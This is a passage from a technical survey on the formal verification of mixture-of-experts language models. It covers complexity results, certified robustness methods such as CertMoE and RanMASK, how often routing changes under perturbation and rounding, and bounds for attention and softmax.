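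The fraction has to be small, since 7.18 million tokens can follow at most 7.18 million paths. The ratio of paths to tokens is more informative. There were 87 distinct paths for every 100 tokens, so most tokens followed a path of their own, and a larger sample would probably have revealed many more paths. The model also used four experts per layer, and counting all four would distinguish more tokens from one another. Gu and colleagues propose a router with fewer effective paths, but even that one produced 5.1 million. A proof must also cover routing patterns that have not appeared in any sample.

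### Two experts per layer can cut a line into 2^L pieces

The formula N^(L × T) is an upper limit, and many of the polyhedra could be empty. The tent map shows that a very simple network can reach the limit. It takes one number x between 0 and 1, and every layer has the same two linear experts:

- If x is below ½, expert A returns 2x.
- If x is at least ½, expert B returns 2 − 2x.

The graph of one layer rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. The layer stretches each half of the input interval over the full range from 0 to 1, so the second layer cuts each half in two. The interval has four pieces after two layers, eight after three, and 2^L after L. Each of the 2^L pieces has length 1/2^L and its own routing pattern, so every possible pattern occurs. For example, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4, and its pattern is A, B, B.

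In a single layer with top-1 routing, by contrast, the linear scores of N experts can divide a line into at most N pieces. Low input dimension therefore keeps the number of pieces a verifier must check small in one layer, but not across many.

The tent map also shows that restricting inputs to a small set helps less as depth increases. Each layer doubles the distance between nearby inputs, so an interval of width 0.001 that meets at most three pieces after ten layers can meet about 1,050 after 20.

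A property can be easy to prove even when a model has many linear pieces. To prove that the tent map's output stays between 0 and 1, a verifier can check in each layer that both experts map their half of that interval back into it. This takes two small checks per layer instead of 2^L linear programs, because the verifier doesn't need to track which experts processed the input in earlier layers. Verification becomes hard when the property depends on a combination of routing choices from many layers.

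### Why verification stays NP-hard

Subset sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the positive whole numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to a target s. We can encode it as a verification problem for a network with two linear experts and one routing decision per layer.

The inputs x₁ to xₙ each lie between 0 and 1. The network carries them through all its layers unchanged, together with a running total that starts at 0. Layer i looks only at xᵢ:

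- If xᵢ is at least ½, the router selects the expert that adds xᵢ − ½ to the total.
- Otherwise, it selects the expert that adds ½ − xᵢ.

After n layers the total is

r = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½|.

Each term is at most ½, and it equals ½ only if its xᵢ is 0 or 1. So r reaches n/2 exactly when every xᵢ is 0 or 1. Such an input selects a subset of the numbers, where xᵢ = 1 includes aᵢ and xᵢ = 0 leaves it out. The last layer is linear and returns r and the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ.

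The property to verify is that no input gives both r = n/2 and a sum of s. The counterexamples are exactly the subsets that add up to s. A complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve subset sum, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a target of 8, the input (1, 1, 0) gives a total of 1.5 and a sum of 8, which refutes the property. If the target is 7, no subset of the numbers adds up to it. Fractional inputs such as (1, 0.8, 0) can reach a sum of 7, but their total is at most 1.3, so the property holds.

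The property can also take the simpler form used for robustness, in which one output must stay below a limit for every input in a box. One more routed layer subtracts the distance between the sum and the target, so the output becomes r − |a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ − s|. This output can reach n/2 exactly when some subset of a₁, …, aₙ sums to s.

Branch and bound on this network searches through subsets of the numbers. Before any split, the tightest linear upper bound on |xᵢ − ½| is the constant ½, so the bounds cannot rule out a total of n/2. After the verifier splits on xᵢ, the term is linear on each side, and the total can reach n/2 only if xᵢ is 0 on the lower side or 1 on the upper side. Each split therefore decides whether to include one number in the subset. The verifier can close a branch early when the remaining numbers can no longer reach the target, but in the worst case it has 2ⁿ branches.

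The problem is hard even though the network is continuous, since both experts add zero at xᵢ = ½. Requiring a minimum router margin would not make it easier, because any counterexample already lies as far from every routing boundary as the input box allows. The linear gating that Yadav and colleagues studied would not help either, because every router here already reads the original input directly.

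Verification is also hard without large numbers. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because a table of reachable sums solves it quickly when they are small, but the same routed layers can also encode 3SAT. Once every xᵢ is 0 or 1, a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the linear condition x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. The output layer can compute one such sum per clause, using only weights of 1 and −1, and a counterexample is an assignment that satisfies every clause.

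Sälzer and Lange's repaired hardness proof uses the same function, |x − ½| − ½, built from two ReLUs. Verification remains just as hard when a router and two linear experts replace those ReLUs.

One layer is enough if k can grow. The layer has 2n experts, two for each input, which return xᵢ − ½ and ½ − xᵢ and use the same values as their scores. In each pair, one score is at least zero and the other is at most zero, so top-n routing selects the non-negative one. Adding the selected outputs with equal weight gives r. This is an extreme case of what Su and colleagues call combinatorial depth, since one layer replaces n layers.

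The problem is also in NP, provided the network is conditionally linear in the strict sense. Sälzer and Lange's certificate argument still applies, but the certificate is the routing pattern (k expert numbers for each layer and token position) instead of the activation pattern, and one linear program checks it. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. Conditional linearity can reduce the number of cases in a particular model, but it does not put verification in an easier complexity class.

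### When verification takes polynomial time

If an input set leaves only u routing decisions open, with N options each, a verifier needs at most N^u linear programs. Ten open decisions between two experts, for example, take at most 1,024. The number of programs is polynomial in the network's size if u is constant or grows in proportion to the logarithm of that size.

Bounding the total number of layers, tokens and selected experts also makes the problem polynomial in N, but this has little practical use. Even with top-1 routing, a 27-layer model like DeepSeek-V2-Lite would have N²⁷ cases per token.

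The number of inputs that can vary matters too. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe a direct algorithm for ReLU networks:

1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. In each region, work out the affine function that feeds the next layer. Each neuron in that layer then switches on or off along a flat boundary.
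3. Cut the region along those boundaries, and use linear programs to discard pieces that are empty or flat.
4. After the last hidden layer, solve one linear program per region and output condition.

With d inputs, n flat boundaries cut a region into at most about n^d pieces. Enumerating the regions of a network with ℓ layers of width n, counting the output layer, takes time of about n^((ℓ − 1)d) times a polynomial. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, there are up to about 10⁸ regions for two inputs and 10⁴⁰ for ten. The same procedure should work for routed layers if the neurons' boundaries are replaced with those where two experts' scores tie, although ties need extra care if the output jumps there.

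Froese and colleagues also prove, under standard assumptions, that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n, even for networks with one hidden layer. This rules out a running time such as 2^d × n², which would be far more manageable than n^d because d would only contribute a constant factor. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3SAT takes exponential time, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so enumerating regions is essentially optimal. The problem remains hard even when every neuron has only a few small weights. Since a ReLU is a router with two linear experts, these limits also apply to conditionally linear networks in general.

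Reducing the input to a single number does not help if depth can grow. With jumps allowed, two linear experts per layer are enough to show this. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and layer i does the following:

- If x is below ½, it replaces x with 2x.
- If x is at least ½, it replaces x with 2x − 1 and adds aᵢ to a running total.

Layer i reads the ith binary digit of x and adds aᵢ to the total if the digit is 1. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, an input of 0.8 starts 0.110 in binary, so the network adds 3 and 5, skips 6 and gets 8. Every subset has an input that selects it, so checking whether the total can equal s is again the subset sum problem.

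Froese and colleagues prove NP-hardness for continuous networks too, using a related construction for ReLU networks with one input and unbounded depth. The early layers extract the digits of the input one after another, and the later layers evaluate a logical formula on them. Restricting a property to one direction in embedding space therefore guarantees an efficient proof only if the network is also shallow.

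### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Decision trees are an older kind of routed model, and they show the same change from easy to hard. A tree is in effect a router with constant experts. It applies a series of tests, such as whether x₃ is below 0.5, and sends the input to one leaf, which returns a constant.

Verifying a single tree is easy because each leaf covers a box of inputs. A verifier can check each leaf to see whether an attacker can reach it and, if so, whether it returns the wrong answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this takes linear time.

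Most practical tree models are ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, and verifying them is NP-complete. With m trees of 64 leaves each, there are up to 64^m combinations of leaves, and the verifier must find the one with the worst total among those that a single input can reach. The trees do not feed into one another, so the difficulty comes entirely from how their leaves combine. The subset-sum network has the same structure: it adds up the outputs of n small routers, each of which reads the original input.

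Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every pair of boxes in a collection overlaps, all the boxes share a common point. A verifier can therefore check a combination of leaves by comparing them in pairs. Verification then becomes a search for the best clique, a set of leaves that are all connected to each other in a graph. Their method works through groups of trees in stages and returns a safe bound even if the user stops it early. It ran hundreds of times faster than an earlier approach based on mixed-integer programming and gave tight bounds for ensembles with hundreds of deep trees.

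Pairwise checks are not enough for a routed language model because its routing cells are not generally boxes. Three half-planes can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, and a verifier needs a linear program to detect this.

Ensembles can also be designed to be easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces a restricted class, called large-spread ensembles, whose robustness can be checked in nearly linear time. The NP-completeness result applies to ensembles in general, so restricted classes like this one can still be verified efficiently.

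### Text generation and undecidability

A language model generates text by running repeatedly, adding one token to its input each time. Each new token requires more routing decisions in every layer. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, the output layer also acts as a top-1 router whose experts are the fixed embeddings of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers.

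A complete verifier always finishes eventually when it checks a single run of a network, but it may not when the number of runs is unlimited. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a ReLU network with hidden layers only four neurons wide. The network takes four numbers and returns four numbers, which become its next input. The paper proves that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

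The construction stores the machine's memory in the digits of two numbers. Both are written in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 stands for the bit 1. The digits 0 and 2 never occur, which leaves gaps between valid encodings, so a continuous network can read the first digit. The third number is working space, and the fourth starts at zero and rises permanently if the simulation reads an invalid digit. A verifier checks a whole box of inputs, most of which encode nothing meaningful, and the fourth number prevents these from producing false counterexamples.

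The difficulty of deciding whether the network can ever reach a forbidden region depends on the time limit T:

| Time limit | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The problem's stated size grows in proportion to T | NP-complete |
| T is written in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The second row is harder because the step limit is written in binary, so 30 digits are enough to set a limit of about a billion steps. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the last row, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, because such an algorithm could decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

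These results also hold for conditionally linear networks, but they apply less directly to language models. The simulated memory needs numbers with unlimited digits, but real hardware rounds to a fixed number of bits. A language model also passes a token, rather than exact numbers, to its next step.

Similar results hold for transformers, with text serving as the memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers with standard softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write out intermediate steps first. Therefore, no algorithm can decide in general what such a model will eventually output.

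Undecidability can arise even without text generation if the input can be arbitrarily long. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove that it is undecidable whether any text makes a given transformer classifier answer "yes", using an idealised model in which attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) extends undecidability to very simple softmax transformers that have no information about word order. These transformers can check whether the number of times each token appears satisfies a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

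A length limit makes the problem decidable again. Sälzer and colleagues find that the bounded problem is NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how the limit is written, just as with the time limit for iterated networks. Real models have a maximum context length, so the undecidability results do not strictly apply to them.

Fixed-precision arithmetic also restores decidability in the settings that Sälzer and colleagues study, but deciding can take extremely long. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N is roughly its size, so the shortest text it accepts can be astronomically long. They conclude that deciding whether a transformer accepts any text takes doubly exponential time under standard assumptions.

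### What the worst case leaves open for trained networks

All these proofs use networks built for the purpose. In the subset-sum network, every routing decision is free and independent, and the property depends on all of them together. Training might produce something similar, but none of the theorems shows that it does. Bournez and colleagues note that their analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Their simulation multiplies numbers by four at every step of the machine, and they expect the problem to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between inputs. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which assumptions would make verification easy and whether trained networks satisfy them.

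Even when a problem is undecidable for a whole class of programs, a tool can quickly prove useful properties of many of them. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any input is undecidable in general, but their tool translates such programs into a language for embedded systems and runs an existing model checker on them. Constructing and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. The programs are only stand-ins for language models, which are much larger.

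The worst case is more relevant if someone may have chosen the weights to make verification difficult. For an ordinary trained model, a better guide is the number of routing decisions that the input set leaves open. If 15 two-way decisions are open, the verifier needs at most 32,768 linear programs, even if the model allows 2^70,600 patterns. Researchers have to measure the number of open decisions for a particular model and prompt because they cannot derive it from complexity theory.

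## How often routing changes in trained language models

Trained routers change their selections easily. In two language models, perturbing the input text changed the selected experts for more than half of all tokens. In a third, numerical differences between two programs running the same model on the same text changed about 10% of selections. Deterministic verifiers usually check an intermediate case, in which every embedding moves slightly, and nobody appears to have published a measurement for it.

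### Selections when words change

Wang and colleagues tested *CertMoE* on three mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Layers | Experts selected | Active / total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 4 of 60 | 2.7 / 14.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 6 of 64 | 2.4 / 16.0 billion |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct | 32 | 2 of 16 | 6.6 / 42.0 billion |

Perturbing film-review sentences from SST-2 changed the experts selected for more than half of the tokens in the Qwen and DeepSeek models. A token counts as changed if even one of its four or six experts is different.

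Their certification method masks 20% of the tokens. If the same rate applied here, the masked tokens alone could not explain the result, and many unmasked tokens must also have changed experts because they received different information about the rest of the sentence through attention.

Masking replaces a token's whole embedding, whereas the radii Zhang and colleagues certified are too small to include any other token's embedding. The selection changes on SST-2 therefore matter for properties about replaced words, but they provide little evidence about small movements in embedding space.

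### How CertMoE works

The method certifies the routing and the answer separately:

1. Mask 20% of the tokens at random and run the model. In each layer, count how many tokens use each expert and note the K most used, where K is the number of experts the router selects per token.
2. Repeat this many times. Each expert's share is the fraction of masked copies in which it is among the K most used.
3. Form a pool from the Z experts with the highest shares, where Z is at least K.
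4. Certify that changing up to d words cannot bring an expert from outside the pool into the top K.
5. Restrict each layer's router to its pool, and certify the restricted model's label by a vote over masked copies.

The final certified radius is the smallest one obtained in any layer or in the label vote.

Step 4 requires the lowest share among the top K to exceed the highest share outside the pool by more than 2βΔ. Here Δ is the probability that a masked copy still shows at least one changed word, and β is the largest probability of selecting an expert in such copies.

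Wang and colleagues used 100 test inputs per dataset and a confidence level of 90%. They took each prediction from 100 masked copies and each bound from 500. They then ran three standard attacks, which could alter as many words as each certificate allowed. For the Qwen model on SST-2, the results depended strongly on the size of the pool:

| Pool | Inputs certified | Certificates broken |
|---|---|---|
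| Exact top-k set | 0% | none issued |
| 12 of 60 experts | 64% | 6.25% |
| 24 of 60 | 69% | 44.9% |
| 36 of 60 | 84% | 48.2% |
| 48 of 60 | 93% | 40.9% |
| No routing certificate | 94% | 33.0% |

The paper lists six experts for the exact set, although this model selects four. The 6.25% figure comes from a small sample, with 4 broken certificates out of 64.

The last row is RanMASK, the ordinary masking method. The other baseline, SelfDenoise, has a language model fill in the masked words before classification. Across the three models, attacks broke 33–39% of the baselines' certificates on SST-2 and 8–30% on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Adding *CertMoE* lowered these rates to 0–12% on SST-2 and 0–17% on AGNews. It also sharply reduced the number of certificates, with the share of SST-2 inputs certified falling from 86–96% to 22–64%.

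### Why the earlier certificates failed

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to routing, but randomized smoothing does not require the classifier to use the same experts each time. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, prove the theorem behind RanMASK treating the classifier as a black box that returns a label for each masked text.

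The masking rate is a more likely cause. If the procedure masks 20% of the words, a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies. A certificate must hold even if an attack switches the votes of all those copies, and the remaining 20% are too few to form a majority.

The formula used by Zeng and colleagues gives the same result. The guaranteed vote share after an attack is

p − βΔ,

where p is the label's original vote share, Δ is the fraction of copies that show a changed word, and β is the label's vote share within those copies. The product βΔ is therefore every vote for the label from a copy that shows a change. Subtracting it leaves at most 1 − Δ, or about 0.2, while a certificate for a two-way label such as SST-2's needs more than 0.5. So at this masking rate, no valid argument of this kind can certify even a one-word change.

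RanMASK's published algorithm may explain why it still issues certificates. The algorithm tries d = 0, 1, 2, ... until the condition fails, but as printed it returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. An input that cannot be certified against even one changed word would then get a radius of 1 instead of 0. This fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, who report a median radius of one word on SST-2 at masking rates of 20–50%, where their own condition cannot hold for one word.

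It is less clear what happened in the *CertMoE* experiments. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode correctly returns the largest radius that satisfies the condition, but they built on the RanMASK method and estimated β from samples. Whatever the cause, the arithmetic also applies to *CertMoE*'s own label vote, which uses 20% masking too. Its certificates may often be true, but the theory does not guarantee them. Wang and colleagues also tried 40% masking, which is still too low.

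Sampling error could add to the failures. If a radius of 1 only means that the label won the original vote, a 53% share of 500 copies is about enough to get a certificate at 90% confidence. If a label's true share is 55%, a fresh vote over 100 copies falls below half about 13% of the time. An attack that tries ten rewordings without changing the true share would then produce at least one apparent failure about three times in four.

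*CertMoE*'s lower failure rates are also weak evidence that routing was the problem. The method rejects many inputs, and those it keeps may be easier. It also takes the smallest of several radii, which can give the attacks fewer words to change. The smaller radius cannot be the whole explanation, because the failure rate was also lower when Wang and colleagues compared attacks that changed the same share of words. But if uncontrolled routing caused the failures, enlarging the pool of experts should gradually raise the failure rate to RanMASK's 33%. Instead, pools of 24 to 48 experts did worse than no restriction. The experiments also lack the most direct test, a comparison with a dense model.

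The finding that the exact top-k set certified no inputs is also hard to interpret, because a valid condition would probably have failed for the larger pools too. These problems do not affect the measured selection changes or the finding that attacks broke about a third of RanMASK's certificates as issued. Those results show that the certificates are unreliable, but they do not show that routing invalidates randomized smoothing.

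A better test would mask well over half of the words, but this reduces accuracy. Zeng and colleagues' classifier was 92.4% accurate on SST-2 with 20% of the words masked, 84.3% with 60% and 81.4% with 80%. Masking reduces accuracy less on news topics, where it was 91.1% with 90% of the words masked. Heavier masking would presumably also change more routing selections, which might make a routing certificate harder to obtain.

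### Selections under rounding errors

The smallest perturbation anyone has measured is the computer's rounding error. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran the same text through the separate program used for training. The two programs do the same mathematics but may add numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the results.

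About 10% of the expert selections differed. A typical token went to different experts in about six of the 48 layers, and 94% of tokens did so in at least one layer. A proof that assumes one exact routing pattern could therefore describe a different computation from the one a deployed model performs.

These changes had a moderate effect on the output. Ma and colleagues measured how much the two programs' predictions differed using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.0015 for the routed model and 0.0006 for a dense model. When the second program reused the first one's routing selections, the routed model's divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing changes caused about half of the discrepancy.

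Developers now work around the problem. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training framework that can save the selected experts for every token and layer and replay them during training. This record is what a verifier would call the routing pattern, so researchers already have the software to measure how patterns vary around a prompt.

Changed selections can be far from independent, which reduces the number of patterns they allow. At six per token, a 100-token prompt would have 600 changed selections, which would allow 2^600 patterns if each were an independent two-way choice. In *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation*, Qinyou Wang (2026) made tiny changes to the weights of the same Qwen model and traced the effects. In one seven-token text, 13 of the 336 selections changed. Experts 45 and 77 had tied exactly in layer 25, and the weight change broke the tie the other way.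 Restoring that one choice restored the other 12 selections. A verifier that branched on the tie would face two patterns there, instead of the 2^13 = 8,192 that 13 independent choices would allow.

In another text, the scores of two experts differed by two units in the last place, or twice the smallest step the number format can represent at that size. Swapping the experts raised the KL divergence from about 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁴, though the most likely next token stayed the same. Qinyou Wang found both cases by looking for the causes of failed updates, so they do not show how common such near-ties are.

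He also proves when a bound derived for one routing pattern survives a change of size r. For every score comparison that determines the routing, the gap predicted by a linear approximation must exceed

½Lr² + e,

where L limits the curvature of the score gap and e limits the rounding error. The proof goes through the routers in order. If all the earlier selections are unchanged, the condition guarantees the next one.

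The theorem covers changes to weights, but the same reasoning should work for changes to embeddings. In a conditionally linear network with no attention or normalisation, the score gaps are affine in the input while the pattern is fixed, so L is zero and only the rounding term remains. For the full Qwen model, Qinyou Wang did not compute L or e but checked each update by running the model. The linear approximation was unreliable at this scale. It predicted a gap of six units in the last place in one case, but the actual gap was minus one, which reversed the selection.

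### How common near-ties are

*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that a selection can change only if some score moves by at least half the router margin. A verifier could therefore use the distribution of margins to work out how many selections might vary across a small input set. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) measured this distribution in small models at the start of training. She called a selection a near-tie if the margin was below 1% of the spread of the token's scores.

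| Experts | Selected per token | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 6.6% |
| 32 | 8 | 11.9% |
| 64 | 16 | 23.3% |

Total and active model size stayed the same as the number of experts increased, so each expert was smaller. Near-ties roughly doubled each time the number of experts doubled. A model five times larger had only slightly more near-ties than the base model (7.8% compared with 6.6%, both with 16 experts).

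Xin also found that margins predict which selections rounding errors will change. After 16 training steps, the 10% of selections with the smallest margins were 65 to 130 times as likely to have changed as the rest. Later in training, the weights of the compared models drifted apart, and selections with large margins changed too. This drift would not affect a verifier, which studies one fixed set of weights.

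These figures come from the first 32 steps of training, in models with about 25 million parameters, and margins may widen with further training. Still, they suggest that designs such as sgatlin, which choose among thousands of tiny experts, may leave many more selections undecided, even though each expert is easy to verify.

### When a change of experts matters

Changing experts is harmless if the old and new experts give similar outputs. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, made this point about image classifiers. They studied the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. For a layer that blends all its experts with softmax weights, they bounded it by the largest Lipschitz constant of any expert plus a term for the router. With two equally weighted experts, the router term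 is

¼ × |f₁ − f₂| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖,

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are their router vectors. The term vanishes if the experts agree where their scores tie.

They also found a possible advantage for linear experts. If the data for each of E experts lie in directions perpendicular to those of the others, each expert can be less sensitive than a single linear model by a factor of up to √E, or up to four with 16 experts. This result assumes fixed routing, so it doesn't cover jumps between experts.

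Puigcerver and colleagues tested a routed image model that selected 2 of 32 experts for each token in every other layer. Adversarial attacks changed many of the selections. For each token, they took all the experts selected before or after the attack and measured the fraction selected at only one of those times. In one layer, this fraction reached about 0.5 under the strongest attack. If every affected token had swapped one of its two experts, about 75% of tokens would have been affected. The routed model still made fewer errors under attack than a dense model with the same backbone, so they suggest that experts give similar outputs near the boundaries between them.

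This is encouraging for verification, although attacks can miss the worst input. It also suggests a verifier could often prove a property without determining which experts the router selects.

### Pools instead of patterns

*CertMoE*'s most useful idea for an exact verifier is restricting each router to a pool of experts. If the pools come from the deterministic test for undecided experts, this restriction does not change the network's output anywhere in the input set. The verifier could bound each layer's output over all selections from the pool without enumerating them.

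Suppose a layer selects two experts from a pool of four and adds their outputs with equal weight. Over the input set, the experts add at least 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon", and the rest of the model adds at least 0.4. The worst selection takes the two lowest values, so the lead is at least

0.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.1.

That proves the property for all six pairs. When the softmax gate weights sum to one, the layer adds a weighted average, which is never below the lowest value in the pool.

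For a pool of 12 experts with k = 4, the verifier would sort 12 numbers instead of checking 495 selections. The reduction is much larger across a whole model. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has routers in 26 of its 27 layers, so for a 100-token prompt the verifier would handle 2,600 pools, one per token in each routed layer, instead of up to about 2^68,000 routing patterns.

The bounds can be loose because a pool discards the link between an input and the experts it selects, so the bound may combine experts that no single input selects together. Later layers then receive wider ranges, which puts more experts in their pools. If the final bound is too weak, the verifier can split the input set on a score comparison and recompute smaller pools on each side. For a strictly conditionally linear network, splitting on every undecided comparison would eventually leave one pattern per branch, and a linear program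 can decide each branch. The method would then be complete, with the pools as the relaxation in branch and bound. Nobody appears to have built such a verifier for a routed language model.

Pools would also help with rounding error. If the score ranges allow for it, the pool includes both experts in a near-tie, and the proof holds whichever one the hardware selects. Given how often two programs disagreed about Qwen's routing, a proof for a deployed model would need this protection even if it covered only one prompt.

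## Why attention and normalisation remain hard when the feedforward layers are linear

Once a verifier has fixed every routing pattern, every feedforward layer is exactly linear. But each transformer block still multiplies input-dependent quantities together, exponentiates some of the results and divides by others. A linear program can't represent any of these operations exactly, so the verifier has to bound them, and the bounds leave gaps that fixing the routing does not close.

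### What stays nonlinear

Ataei writes one attention head as a short chain of formulas. Leaving out constant terms, let xⱼ be the vector at position j and let i be the position whose output the head computes. With a causal mask, j runs from 1 to i:

zⱼ = normalise(xⱼ)

sⱼ = zᵢ · Mzⱼ

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

output = a₁Nz₁ + … + aᵢNzᵢ

M and N are fixed matrices that come from the trained weights. Every line multiplies two things that change with the input:

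| Step | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the vector xⱼ | one divided by the spread of xⱼ |
| Score | the query position's vector zᵢ | the key position's vector zⱼ |
| Softmax | exp(sⱼ) | one divided by the total of the exponentials |
| Output | the attention weight aⱼ | the value Nzⱼ |

Schug's affine version of the whole sgatlin model avoids all four products only by freezing the attention weights and normalisation statistics, which vary over any region of inputs.

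There are also many of these products. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with 64-dimensional queries, keys and values. In a 100-token prompt, each head computes attention for 5,050 pairs of positions. Each pair needs 64 multiplications for the score and 64 for the output, or about 93 million products across the model. The feedforward layers have 3.7 million activation functions for the same prompt. Replacing those layers with linear experts would therefore remove only about 4% of the nonlinear operations, although a raw count is a poor measure of how much each operation loosens a bound.

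Normalisation causes trouble because its numerator and divisor depend on the same vector. Many recent models use a simple variant that divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries. Take the vector (x₁, 1), with x₁ between 1 and 3. The first output is

x₁ / √((x₁² + 1)/2),

which rises from 1 to 1.34. Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and the divisor separately. It combines the largest numerator, 3, with the smallest divisor, 1, and returns a range of 0.45 to 3. No vector with two entries can produce an output above 1.42, because a large entry also increases its own divisor.

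### The softmax, given the scores

Given a range for each score, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's method, Vertex-Softmax, computes the exact worst case for the softmax. This shows that the softmax is manageable once a verifier has those ranges, although the researchers attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to it.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values add −1, 1 and 2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Lyon", and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 2. The head's output is the weighted average of −1, 1 and 2. If all the other scores stay fixed, raising one score moves this average steadily in one direction, so the worst case puts every score at one end of its range. That leaves 2³ = 8 combinations. The worst combination also gives high scores to the tokens with the lowest values, so after sorting the values only four candidates remain:

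| Tokens with a high score | Lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.25 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.40 |
| all | 0.67 |

The lead is therefore at least 0.25. A verifier that bounded each attention weight separately would give the first token a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.2 each, for a lead of only 0.1. Those weights add up to 0.9, but softmax weights always add up to 1. With K tokens, the method checks K + 1 candidates instead of 2^K.

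Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small attention models that classify images. On a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, it certified 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% using the standard CROWN bounds. On a model that distinguishes all ten digits, it certified only 12.9%, compared with 3.3% using CROWN, even with smaller changes of 0.02. In small attention experiments, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, while a branch-and-bound search took 268 to 395 seconds.

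They also prove that no method that uses only the range of each score can do better. Any improvement has to use the dependencies between the quantities: all the scores at one position share a query, and each token's vector determines both its score and its value.

### Why the products are harder

Ataei traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. He proves that finding the worst case of a single head is NP-hard if the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes, even with two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is intractable. A transformer whose feedforward layers are all linear therefore still contains a problem as hard as verifying a ReLU network.

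If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy. Let hⱼ be the amount that token j's value adds to the lead of "Lyon" over "Paris". The head's contribution to that lead stays at or below a limit t exactly when

exp(s₁)(h₁ − t) + … + exp(sᵢ)(hᵢ − t) ≤ 0.

This follows from multiplying the weighted average by its divisor, which is always positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately. It then searches for the smallest t that satisfies the inequality.

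The same idea gives an exact answer for word substitutions, even when the query token can change. Suppose each of 20 tokens has ten permitted alternatives, which makes 10²⁰ versions of the prompt. The verifier can fix each of the ten possible queries in turn and choose the worst alternative for every other token separately, which takes only about 1,900 evaluations for each value of t. Normalisation adds no error here, because the verifier can normalise the vector for every alternative in advance.

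This shortcut works for one head in the first layer. Different heads may have different worst substitutions, so adding their separate worst cases gives a bound that is safe but no longer exact. From the second layer on, attention has already mixed the tokens, so their vectors no longer vary independently. Even if the final token is unchanged, its query in these layers depends on the rest of the prompt.

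### Planes around a product

A verifier usually bounds a product with planes. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 2. Their product is at most 2q, because k is at most 2, and at most 2k, because q is at most 2. Shi and colleagues' 2020 method always uses a plane of the first type. This plane is exact along two edges of the square of possible values, but at q = 2 and k = 0 it gives 4, while the product is 0.

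Using whichever plane is lower would be more accurate, but the lower of two planes is not itself a plane. If a verifier kept both for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues get around this with the identity

min(2q, 2k) = 2q − ReLU(2q − 2k).

The verifier can then relax the ReLU with an adjustable line, as it would in an ordinary network. For a slope α between 0 and 1, this gives the upper bound

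2(1 − α)q + 2αk.

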